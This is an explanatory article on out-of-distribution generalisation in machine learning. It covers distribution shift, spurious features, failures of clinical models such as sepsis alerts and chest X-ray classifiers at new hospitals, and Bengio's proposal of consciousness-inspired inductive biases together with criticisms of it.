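# Out-of-distribution generalisation: Bengio's programme, the proposed remedies and the evidence for them

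## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data that differ in kind from its training data, not just on new examples of the same kind. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore tell the two animals apart with very few errors by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so, or predicts the opposite, once conditions change.

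Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, has made out-of-distribution generalisation a central aim of his research. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, see a large gap between machine learning and human intelligence in this ability, and they propose to close it by building more structure into neural networks. They consider larger and more diverse datasets important but not sufficient. Whether such datasets are sufficient is still disputed, and following the dispute requires some concepts from statistics and the theory of causation.

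### The assumption behind ordinary training

To build a spam filter, people label thousands of emails by hand, and an algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. The rule then sorts unlabelled mail. Statistical learning theory describes mathematically when this works. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the theory assumes a single probability distribution P over pairs of an input X (the email) and a label Y (spam or not). Every training example and every later email is an independent draw from P. P is unknown and can be any distribution, but it must stay fixed. This assumption is usually abbreviated as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

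The goal is a rule with low true error, which is how often the rule would be wrong on average over all of P. Nobody can compute the true error because P is unknown, so the obvious strategy is to pick the rule with the smallest error on the training examples, which can be computed. This strategy is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Ordinary neural network training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error, is largely a version of ERM.

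The i.i.d. assumption justifies the strategy. For one fixed rule and n independent examples, the probability that the measured error and the true error differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples and an ε of two percentage points, that is less than one in a thousand. This bound requires the rule to be chosen without using the examples. A rule that memorises every training email and calls everything else "not spam" has a training error of zero but misses any spam it has not memorised, so theorists also have to limit the set of rules from which the algorithm may choose. Practitioners usually keep back a test set that plays no part in choosing the rule, so the simple bound holds for the error measured on that set.

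This guarantee is strong, but it applies only to P. A test set from P can estimate the error on P to within one or two percentage points without guaranteeing anything about the error on any other distribution.

### What is left without it

Goyal and Bengio argue that if we drop the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and don't replace it with another, we can say nothing about generalisation to a changed distribution. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example. Suppose everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa, while the images stay the same. No number of unlabelled images could distinguish the new situation from the old one, and a classifier that was always right before the change would always be wrong after it.

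Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a milder example, in which nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then receives one in which that pixel is yellow. The training data fit both the rule "report the animal" and the rule "report the animal if the pixel is red, and the opposite animal if it is yellow", but the two rules disagree on every yellow-pixel photograph. The network can represent either rule about equally easily, and more training data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Aaronson and colleagues identify this as the "grue" puzzle, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every green emerald examined so far also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some future date and blue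 afterwards.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that every learner needs one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen examples, averaged over all possible two-class problems.

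Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, get a similar result by counting. Their example uses functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to predict the value at 0. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the observations equally well and gives 9. The observations alone therefore give no reason to prefer one value over another. Past experience with other problems cannot supply that preference from scratch either, because the same count applies to a sequence of whole problems.

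The theorems matter less in practice than they seem to, because they average over all conceivable problems, and nearly all of those are noise. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real datasets are highly compressible, in the sense that a short program can reproduce their labels, and that neural networks also favour simple patterns, sometimes even before any training. A general preference for simplicity may therefore help a lot on ordinary problems. It is less clear that it helps after a shift, since Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that spurious features are often easier to detect than the phenomenon of interest. In a photo of a cow on grass, for example, the large patch of green is simpler than the shape of the cow.

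Designers can also build in a more specific bias. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Goyal and Bengio describe such built-in structure as "training data in disguise", meaning that structure and additional data can substitute for each other.

### Kinds of shift

Any guarantee beyond P therefore needs an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one. The assumption is usually about which part of the distribution changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three cases of distribution shift, a difference between the distributions of the training data and later data.

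In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links them to labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be tested on cartoons of them, which should still be labelled as cats and dogs. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the kind of input that goes with each label stays the same. A model that diagnoses diseases from symptoms encounters label shift when one disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region.

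Some of these changes are fairly benign. If the new distribution only makes certain familiar inputs more common, one can weight each training example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and train as before. This method fails for inputs that had probability zero in training, because the ratio becomes infinite. Aaronson and colleagues think people mostly care about this harder case in practice. To address it, they assume that the learned rule and the true rule each depend on only a few features, and that the two distributions match on those features. With enough training data, the error then stays low however much everything else changes. The yellow pixel does no harm in this case, provided the learner prefers the rule with fewer features.

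Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, use a coarser division from work on benchmarks. In diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region unseen in training but the underlying process is unchanged, as with the cartoons. In correlation shift, a spurious link from the training data weakens or reverses, as with the cow on the beach. A method that handles one may not help with the other, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that a single model can hardly address every solvable kind of shift at once.

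Systematic generalisation, also called compositional generalisation, is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Such combinations are a special case of inputs with zero probability in training. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of a model that is trained on blue rectangles and green triangles and then given a blue triangle. The training data cover two of the four possible combinations of colour and shape. People find this step trivial, but everything blue in the training data is also a rectangle, so the data don't determine whether "blue" refers to the colour or the shape. Here too, the model needs an inductive bias to choose between the two meanings.

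### Answering, adapting and abstaining

Goyal and Bengio want a learner to do well on a new distribution either immediately (zero-shot generalisation) or after a few examples from it (a form of transfer learning or adaptation). Those few examples can make a large difference. A handful of labelled animals would reveal the overnight swap of cats and dogs, and one labelled photograph with a yellow pixel would show which of the two rules is right in Aaronson and colleagues' example. A model's quick adaptation therefore does not show that it would have been right without the new examples.

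OOD detection is a different task from OOD generalisation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as spotting inputs that come from a different distribution, typically so that the system can decline to answer. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object, none of them dinosaurs, should refuse to classify a picture of a dinosaur. But if cats are one of the ten kinds, a cartoon cat has a correct label, and generalising means producing it. Detecting unusual inputs also differs from detecting errors, since a model can classify a strange image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly.

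### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Causal theory gives a more principled account of what may change and what should stay the same. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, for example from smoking to lung disease and from lung disease to coughing. A causal mechanism is the process by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. An intervention changes one variable or mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppressing patients' coughs with a drug leaves their lung disease in place, whereas curing the disease also stops the coughing it caused. The correlation between disease and coughing is not enough to predict this difference.

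Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, apply this picture to hospitals. Each hospital is an environment (or domain), a source of data with its own distribution. They assume that the mechanisms are the same everywhere, although the patients differ. As an invented example, suppose that in every hospital 80% of patients with a disease cough, and 10% of the others do. In a general hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease, a coughing patient has a 47% chance of having it. In a specialist hospital, where half of patients have it, the chance is 89%. A model trained in the specialist hospital to infer the disease from the cough will greatly overestimate coughing patients' risk in the general one, even though the disease is linked to coughing in the same way in both.

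Prediction from cause to effect is safer. If smoking leads to the disease at the same rate everywhere, a predictor based on smoking carries over to other hospitals, however many smokers each one treats. Such a predictor is called invariant because it uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. It is less accurate than a predictor that also uses symptoms, because symptoms help identify who has the disease.

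With images, it is harder to say what the variables are. Arjovsky and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that causation holds between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. A causal representation is a set of such high-level variables, with the causal links between them, that a model has recovered from raw inputs. The direction of causation can also be contentious. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students. One reports Schölkopf's view that an image of a handwritten digit is an effect of the digit the writer had in mind. The other disagrees and argues that in most image classification the label is an effect of the image, because a human annotator looked at the image and wrote down an answer.

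### The coloured digits

In the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues test their training method, invariant risk minimisation, on a small artificial dataset they devised, which has become a standard example. They started from MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another. They then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so even a perfect reading of the shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

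| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM pools the two training environments, and the best rule on the pooled data is to predict from colour. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often, so using shape as well would not change any prediction. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, where guessing would have scored 50%. The small excess over the 85% that colour alone gives in training must come from memorising particular training images. When they trained on grey versions of the digits, which removed the colour cue, the test score was 73.0%.

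More images from the same two environments would only have made the colour rule look better established. Comparing the environments shows that colour is the less stable cue, because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape is correct 75% of the time in both. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the data discards this information. Even so, treating a small variation as a sign that the colour rule may reverse is a bet. If colour had still agreed with the label 85% of the time in the test environment, a model that ignored it would have been ten percentage points less accurate than one that used it.

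### Out of which distribution?

"Out of distribution" describes a relation between some data and a stated training distribution. If Arjovsky and colleagues had included images from the third environment in the training set, the same images would no longer have been out of distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detection methods, accordingly begins its definition by fixing a reference distribution. In practice, the boundary of that distribution is unclear. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), only the training examples are unambiguously inside it, and whether a slightly degraded photograph still belongs is a matter of choice.

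The label "out of distribution" also doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a system that learns by acting can be put out of distribution by a new starting position, a different sensor, altered dynamics or a different reward. Readers therefore need to know both what changed and what the model was trained on to interpret a claim that it generalises out of distribution. Cartoons of cats are in distribution for a model trained on much of the public internet, but for many other inputs it is hard to tell whether they are.

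## Failures recorded when trained models are used in new places

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may know its accuracy only from the developer's tests. If the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, a good score does not guarantee similar accuracy elsewhere, and doctors may trust the model more than they should. This risk is the practical reason for treating OOD generalisation as a central problem.

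Researchers usually check whether a model works in new places through external validation, which tests the finished model at a site that played no part in building it. An internal test uses new cases from the sites that supplied the training data. Neither test includes cases the model was trained on, so memorising training examples doesn't explain a gap between the two scores.

Most medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so halving every patient's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, although the model would then miss many more patients at a fixed alarm threshold.

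### Chest X-rays and the marks of a hospital

In an early study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai but 0.717 on NIH images. One trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

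The largest gap appeared when the researchers trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. It scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The first score is misleading because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would therefore score 0.861 without using the X-rays. A network can easily tell the two hospitals apart. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either, so the apparent drop came largely from the inflated 0.931.

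Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Signs of which hospital an image came from acted as a spurious feature, like the pasture behind the cows. Because the researchers changed only each hospital's pneumonia rate, the experiment supports a causal explanation better than a comparison of hospitals would.

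Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but performed poorly on those from new ones. They attributed the gap to factors such as differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 in 27,697 patients, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

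The two tests differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in where they were run. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepts Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the doctors' own judgement.

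Wong and colleagues also ran the original model at four American health systems. Although they used the same clinical definition of sepsis throughout, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A validation at the upper end of that range would have been a poor guide to the model's performance at a hospital at the lower end.

### Between Boston and Amsterdam

*Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (Tan, Froese and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model transfers in both directions between a hospital in Boston and one in Amsterdam. The model is a recurrent neural network that reads hourly intensive-care records and predicts septic shock, the most severe complication of sepsis. The records covered about 59,000 admissions in Boston and 23,000 in Amsterdam. The researchers trained the same network design on each collection and on both together,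 then tested it on held-back admissions. The table gives the AUROC for each combination. The score for training and testing in Boston comes from the original paper on the network.

| Training data | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The size of the gap depends on the comparison. The Boston model's score fell by 0.06 when it was moved to Amsterdam. But a model trained in Amsterdam scored 0.89 on the same patients, so importing the Boston model instead of training one locally would have lowered the score there by 0.12. In the other direction, the Amsterdam model scored 0.29 lower in Boston than at home, and 0.23 lower than the local Boston model. Comparing two models on the same patients is usually more informative, because some groups of patients are harder to rank than others.

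Training on both collections gave better results than importing a model from the other hospital, and Tan and colleagues conclude that more diverse data may improve generalisation. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the pooled training set included patients from both hospitals, so neither was new to the model. The pooled model also did worse than the local model in both cities. Testing whether training on two hospitals prepares a model for an unfamiliar one would require data from a third.

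The researchers offer several explanations for the drops. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Amsterdam recorded age only in bands, to protect privacy, and the two hospitals used different scales to rate sedation. Shock was also much rarer in Amsterdam, where 0.55% of the hourly labels were positive, compared with 8.82% in Boston. The Amsterdam model therefore had about a tenth as many patients with shock to learn from, which could partly explain its poor performance in Boston.

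These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't establish how much each contributed. Tan and colleagues suggest that Amsterdam models transfer better than Boston ones because Boston's records are more fine-grained, although the AUROC figures indicate the opposite. The researchers also rescaled each hospital's measurements using that hospital's own averages, which gave the imported model some information about its new environment. A hospital that used the model without this adjustment might see a different drop in performance, quite possibly a larger one.

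### A score that held up

Epic released a second version of its sepsis alert in 2022, and it performed about as well in external tests as in the company's own. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues evaluated the alert on 227,091 hospital and emergency-department visits at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

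Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, and Wong and colleagues cannot say how it would have performed without that step. The result is therefore evidence that the model can adapt to a new site with local data, but not that it generalises without such data. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

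Despite these good results, a hospital could not copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at a score of 37. At such thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the flagged visits would be false alarms. Wong and colleagues found weaker performance at the two systems made up only of large referral hospitals, where patients are more complex and sepsis tends to begin later in the stay. They suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than infections that develop in hospital.

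The scoring method can affect a model's measured performance as much as the choice of hospital. The alert recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so a long stay produces hundreds of predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the updated alert in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. This difference of 0.24 is about as large as the Amsterdam model's shortfall in Boston, even though the model and patients were the same. Internal and external scores are therefore comparable only if both use the same method.

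Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system developed for Duke University Hospital, may be another success. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of the system on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system that was new to the model. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), a review of sepsis treatment, reports that Sepsis Watch performed strongly across health systems, but describes such results as uncommon.

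### Causes and frequency

External validations show that a model's performance can drop when it is used at a new hospital, and roughly by how much. They are much less useful for identifying the cause, because hospitals differ in many ways at once. Boston and Amsterdam, for example, had different patients, laboratory routines and record systems. To estimate the effect of the missing urea measurements alone, one could delete urea measurements from the Boston test records until the same share was missing as in Amsterdam, then test the Boston model again.

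Successes are also hard to attribute to a single cause. The second version of Epic's alert beat the first at all four health systems, but it combined a different algorithm, corrections to earlier design problems and fine-tuning at each site. Any of these could have produced most of the improvement.

The cause of a failure affects which remedy can work. An invariant predictor might learn to ignore a metal marker on an X-ray, but it can't supply the result of a blood test that a hospital rarely records. A better training method won't settle a disagreement between two groups about what counts as sepsis. A model that ranks patients well but raises too many alarms may need only a new threshold.

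It is also hard to tell how common failure is, because the published record could be biased in either direction. Striking failures may be easier to publish than uneventful successes, but developers have little reason to publicise their own disappointing results. The published record is also small compared with actual use. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using its updated alert, whereas the study by Wong and colleagues covered nine. Scores also do not always fall at a new site. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of their five comparisons, and they note that an external score can be higher than the internal one, for example if the new site has cleaner labels or clearer cases.

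### Untested claims in machine maintenance

A similar problem arises in industry, where a model that predicts when a bearing or a battery will fail may be used at loads, speeds or temperatures that its training data did not include. One proposed remedy is physics-informed machine learning, which builds physical knowledge into the model or its training. For example, engineers can penalise a network during training whenever it predicts that a worn part has repaired itself. This is a deliberate inductive bias, and one might hope that it would keep working under new conditions, since the laws of physics are the same in every factory.

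*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of this approach. The studies consistently report more accurate predictions, and some also report better generalisation. But most of the evidence for generalisation comes from conditions the training data already covered, even if the researchers had held back the particular test cases. Performance on new conditions, environments or machines was "almost never targeted directly". This literature therefore reports few drops like those measured in hospitals, but that is not evidence that the models transfer well.

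Simulated training data make claims of better generalisation harder to assess. Some researchers use a physical simulator to generate examples of conditions they have rarely measured. This increases coverage, the share of possible conditions that the training data contain. If the resulting model beats one trained only on real measurements, the improvement may come from the extra data, and Braun and colleagues warn against mistaking this for a better ability to generalise. The distinction may matter little to a factory that only wants a working model, as long as the simulator covers the conditions in which the machine will run.

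Only a minority of the studies compare a physics-informed model with the same model without the physics. Most use simpler models as the baseline, so the gains could also come from a larger network or more engineering effort. In one of the better tests, on faults in a diesel engine, researchers fed the outputs of a physical engine model into a neural network. This network coped better with unseen engine speeds than one that used sensor data alone, which is direct evidence of some extrapolation, though only for test-bench data from that engine.

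## Why Bengio made this problem central, and what he proposed

Engineers can build the physics of a diesel engine into a neural network because they know the equations, but nobody has equations for recognising a cow or for most of the situations a household robot might meet. Bengio therefore proposed building in more general assumptions about how the world is organised, taken from research on human conscious thought, and letting the network learn the rest. He developed this programme between 2017 and 2022, and his current work on AI safety still uses parts of it.

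### From the consciousness prior to System 2

In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposed a "prior", or inductive bias, based on the observation that a person is conscious of very little at any one moment. In his design, one network turns everything the system perceives into a very large internal state. An attention mechanism, which weighs items by relevance and passes on a weighted mix, then selects a few elements to form a much smaller "conscious state". The system uses this small state to predict other high-level quantities instead of pixels. For example, it is very hard to predict exactly where each block in a falling pile will land, but often easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

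The paper reported no experiments. An attention mechanism trained only to make accurate predictions would pick out trivially predictable things, and Bengio left open what else to train it for. He also made no claim yet about generalising to new distributions.

That claim appeared in a revised version that Bengio posted on 2 December 2019. Nine days later, he gave a lecture on the same ideas at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both the revision and the lecture use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, intuitive and hard to put into words, as when someone recognises a dog or senses that a move in the board game Go is good. System 2, which includes planning and reasoning, is slow and sequential, and people can describe its steps. Bengio uses System 1 to mean roughly what deep learning already did well and System 2 to mean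 what it still lacked.

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) thought that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He put OOD generalisation first on his list of what was missing. Goyal and Bengio's paper, which they revised in 2022, is the fullest statement of the programme.

### The argument

The argument begins with agents, which act in the world as well as observe it. The data for a system that only classifies photographs may never change, but an agent changes its own data whenever it moves somewhere new or alters its surroundings, and other agents change the data too. Goyal and Bengio give the examples of a person who moves to another country and a labyrinth in which someone has locked some of the doors. Distribution shift is normal for such learners, so they need something to replace the i.i.d.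 assumption.

The next premise is that people cope with such changes by thinking deliberately. A driver on the usual route home can chat with a passenger, but has to stop talking and concentrate at an unexpected road block. Goyal and Bengio suggest that conscious attention may have evolved because people keep encountering new distributions. They argue that it helps by letting people recombine knowledge they already have.

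Science fiction is their main example. A reader can understand a story about events that have never happened to anyone, and guess how it will end. The events have zero probability under the distribution of the reader's experience, so no amount of further experience of the same kind would include them. The reader can follow the story because its parts and the ways such parts interact are familiar. In his lecture, Bengio gave the more practical example of a person trapped in a car who can work out that the headrest will break the window.

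The last two premises are that designers can build the structure behind this ability into neural networks, much as they already build in convolution, and that more data and computing power, though important, are not enough without that structure.

### The proposed biases

Goyal and Bengio assume that the variables people reason about consciously usually have names and are often causes or effects. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" is a strong prediction involving very few variables. It is very difficult to find a similar rule that predicts one pixel from three others. A network that has to express its knowledge in short, strong statements should therefore learn to represent things like balls and hands. Training it on language paired with what the words refer to would also encourage this. The hope is that such a network would represent a cow separately from the pasture,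 so that its representation of the cow would stay the same if the cow were moved to a beach.

Another assumption is that a change in distribution usually comes from a change in only one or a few mechanisms. Actions happen at a particular place and time, so they can directly affect only a few high-level variables. The invented example of the two hospitals, which differ only in how common the disease is, shows why this could help. A model that stores the disease rate and the two coughing rates has to update only the disease rate, from 10% to 50%. A model that stores the same information as the overall rate of coughing and the risk of disease with and without a cough has to update all three numbers, from 17% to 45%, from 47% to 89% and from 2% to 18%. A model with fewer numbers to update should need fewer examples from the new hospital. Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in simulations with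 two variables.

Goyal and Bengio also assume that dependencies between high-level variables are sparse, meaning that each one involves only a few variables. They express this with a factor graph, which writes the joint probability of a set of variables S as a product:

P(S) = (1/Z) · f₁(S₁) · f₂(S₂) · … · fₘ(Sₘ)

Each factor f depends only on its own small subset of the variables, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries. If 30 factors of three variables each are enough to describe the same distribution, they need only 240 numbers. The training data then have to cover only the eight possible combinations within each factor, so the model can assign a sensible probability to a combination of all 20 variables that never occurred in training.

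Sparsity is a weaker assumption than the independence assumed by many earlier attempts to separate the factors behind data. Bengio points out that knives and forks are different things but often appear together, so they are not independent. Goyal and Bengio extend sparsity to time by assuming that the causal chains that matter for a decision have only a few links, even if the events in them are far apart.

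The assumption about modules is that knowledge consists of general rules that apply to many different things. An example is "if any human is hungry, that human looks for food", which applies to everyone, unlike "if John is hungry, he looks for food". A module is a part of a network with its own parameters, and ideally each module would learn one such rule or mechanism. The same module could then predict the motion of two balls with different colours and masses. If one mechanism changed, only the module that handles it would need retraining. Bengio and colleagues had already built a network based on this idea, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, which he presented in the lecture.

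Modules also need a way to communicate, so Goyal and Bengio borrow global workspace theory, an account of consciousness developed by the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialist processes that work in parallel and unconsciously. They share a workspace with room for only a few items, and whatever enters it becomes available to all of them. Because the workspace is small, each step of reasoning can involve only a few variables, which suits a world with sparse dependencies. The workspace also encourages modules to use a common code, which makes them easier to swap and recombine. For example, a module that responds to fire needs to receive the same message whether another module has detected smoke or flames.

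Attention is the natural tool for building such a workspace. It can pass on each piece of content with a "key" that identifies it, like a variable name in a computer program. A module can then apply the same operation to any item with a suitable key. But standard attention blends many items, while the theory suggests selecting only one or a few.

Finally, Goyal and Bengio want networks to learn at several speeds. Networks can learn stable knowledge, such as how images relate to objects, slowly from many examples, but they have to learn quickly about what has just changed. Meta-learning is one way to do this. The model adapts to one situation after another in an inner loop, while an outer loop adjusts the slower parameters so that the next adaptation goes better. In the lecture, Bengio proposed using performance after a distribution shift as the outer loop's training signal, so that training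 would directly reward OOD generalisation.

Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that how to implement these biases efficiently and combine them in one system was still an open question. Their programme is a set of assumptions that many designs could use, which makes it hard to test, because the failure of one design would not refute it.

### Is more data enough?

The most disputable premise is that scale is insufficient. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that general methods that use growing computing power have consistently beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Goyal and Bengio partly agree. They cite Sutton when they list scaling as another way to narrow the gap with human cognition, and they concede that even good built-in biases may help less when datasets are very large. Imperfect biases can then do harm by steering a network away from what it would have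 learned from the data.

This concession weakens the word "insufficient", because if data can substitute for structure, enough data should in principle make up for missing structure. They suspect that the amount needed could grow exponentially, which would make the substitution impractical, but only measurements can settle whether it does.

The science fiction example also leaves open whether more varied data would help. It shows only that more data from the same distribution cannot cover an event with zero probability. Someone who has read hundreds of strange stories is better prepared for the next one, and a language model can train on far more of them than any person could read. Varied data might also lead an ordinary network to learn much of the structure that Bengio wanted to build in. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, already do much of what he assigned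 to System 2 in 2019, and do so without a separate workspace or explicit causal modules.

However, nobody can say with confidence how far such learning will carry over to new situations. In September 2026 Turing Post quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization". Scaling's success so far is strong evidence that it can go further, but no theory predicts which kinds of distribution shift it will handle.

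### Are explicit symbols necessary?

Some critics of deep learning think Bengio's proposal doesn't go far enough. Early AI researchers wrote explicit rules by hand. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 1970s diagnostic program with hundreds of if-then rules gathered from doctors. Such a rule applies to any patient who meets its conditions, so it handles new combinations automatically. However, the program left out any expertise that doctors couldn't put into words. Many researchers now favour neurosymbolic hybrids, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus grants that large language models have at least a little room to improve, but disputes that this will be enough to reach human-level AI.

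Bengio wants the same benefits as the symbolic tradition, including systematic generalisation and rules that apply to any suitable object. He rejects its methods because systems of hand-written rules don't learn efficiently from large amounts of data, handle uncertainty poorly and have no link to perception. He argues that adding a logic program on top of a neural network might not work either, because the logic would lose the network's ability to represent uncertainty and context. He therefore wants networks to learn approximate versions of variables and rules. The main question is whether these approximations are good enough, since a symbolic rule applies equally well to every allowed input, whereas a learned one may work less well the further an input is from the training data.

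One piece of evidence in the lecture supports the symbolic side at least as well as Bengio's. He showed a 2015 paper by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum on learning handwritten characters from a single example. By representing each character as a small program, their model matched people on a difficult classification task and beat the deep learning methods of the time. The result is evidence that compositional structure is useful, but it doesn't show that the structure should be built into a neural network.

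### Do people really generalise so well?

The case for copying human thought depends on people being good at OOD generalisation. Goyal and Bengio support this mostly with everyday examples, such as drivers who manage under unfamiliar traffic rules. One could reply that people often fail in new situations too, as when visitors from Britain look the wrong way before crossing a street in Paris. Everyday examples can't show how often people succeed, or whether they would beat a machine on the same task.

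Goyal and Bengio themselves also limit the claim. They note that people can apply a newly stated rule at once, but awkwardly and slowly, and that fluency takes practice. People quickly learn concepts they can define in terms of familiar ones, but take much longer to learn a completely new skill or kind of object. If so, human generalisation is strong mainly where people can recombine what they already know.

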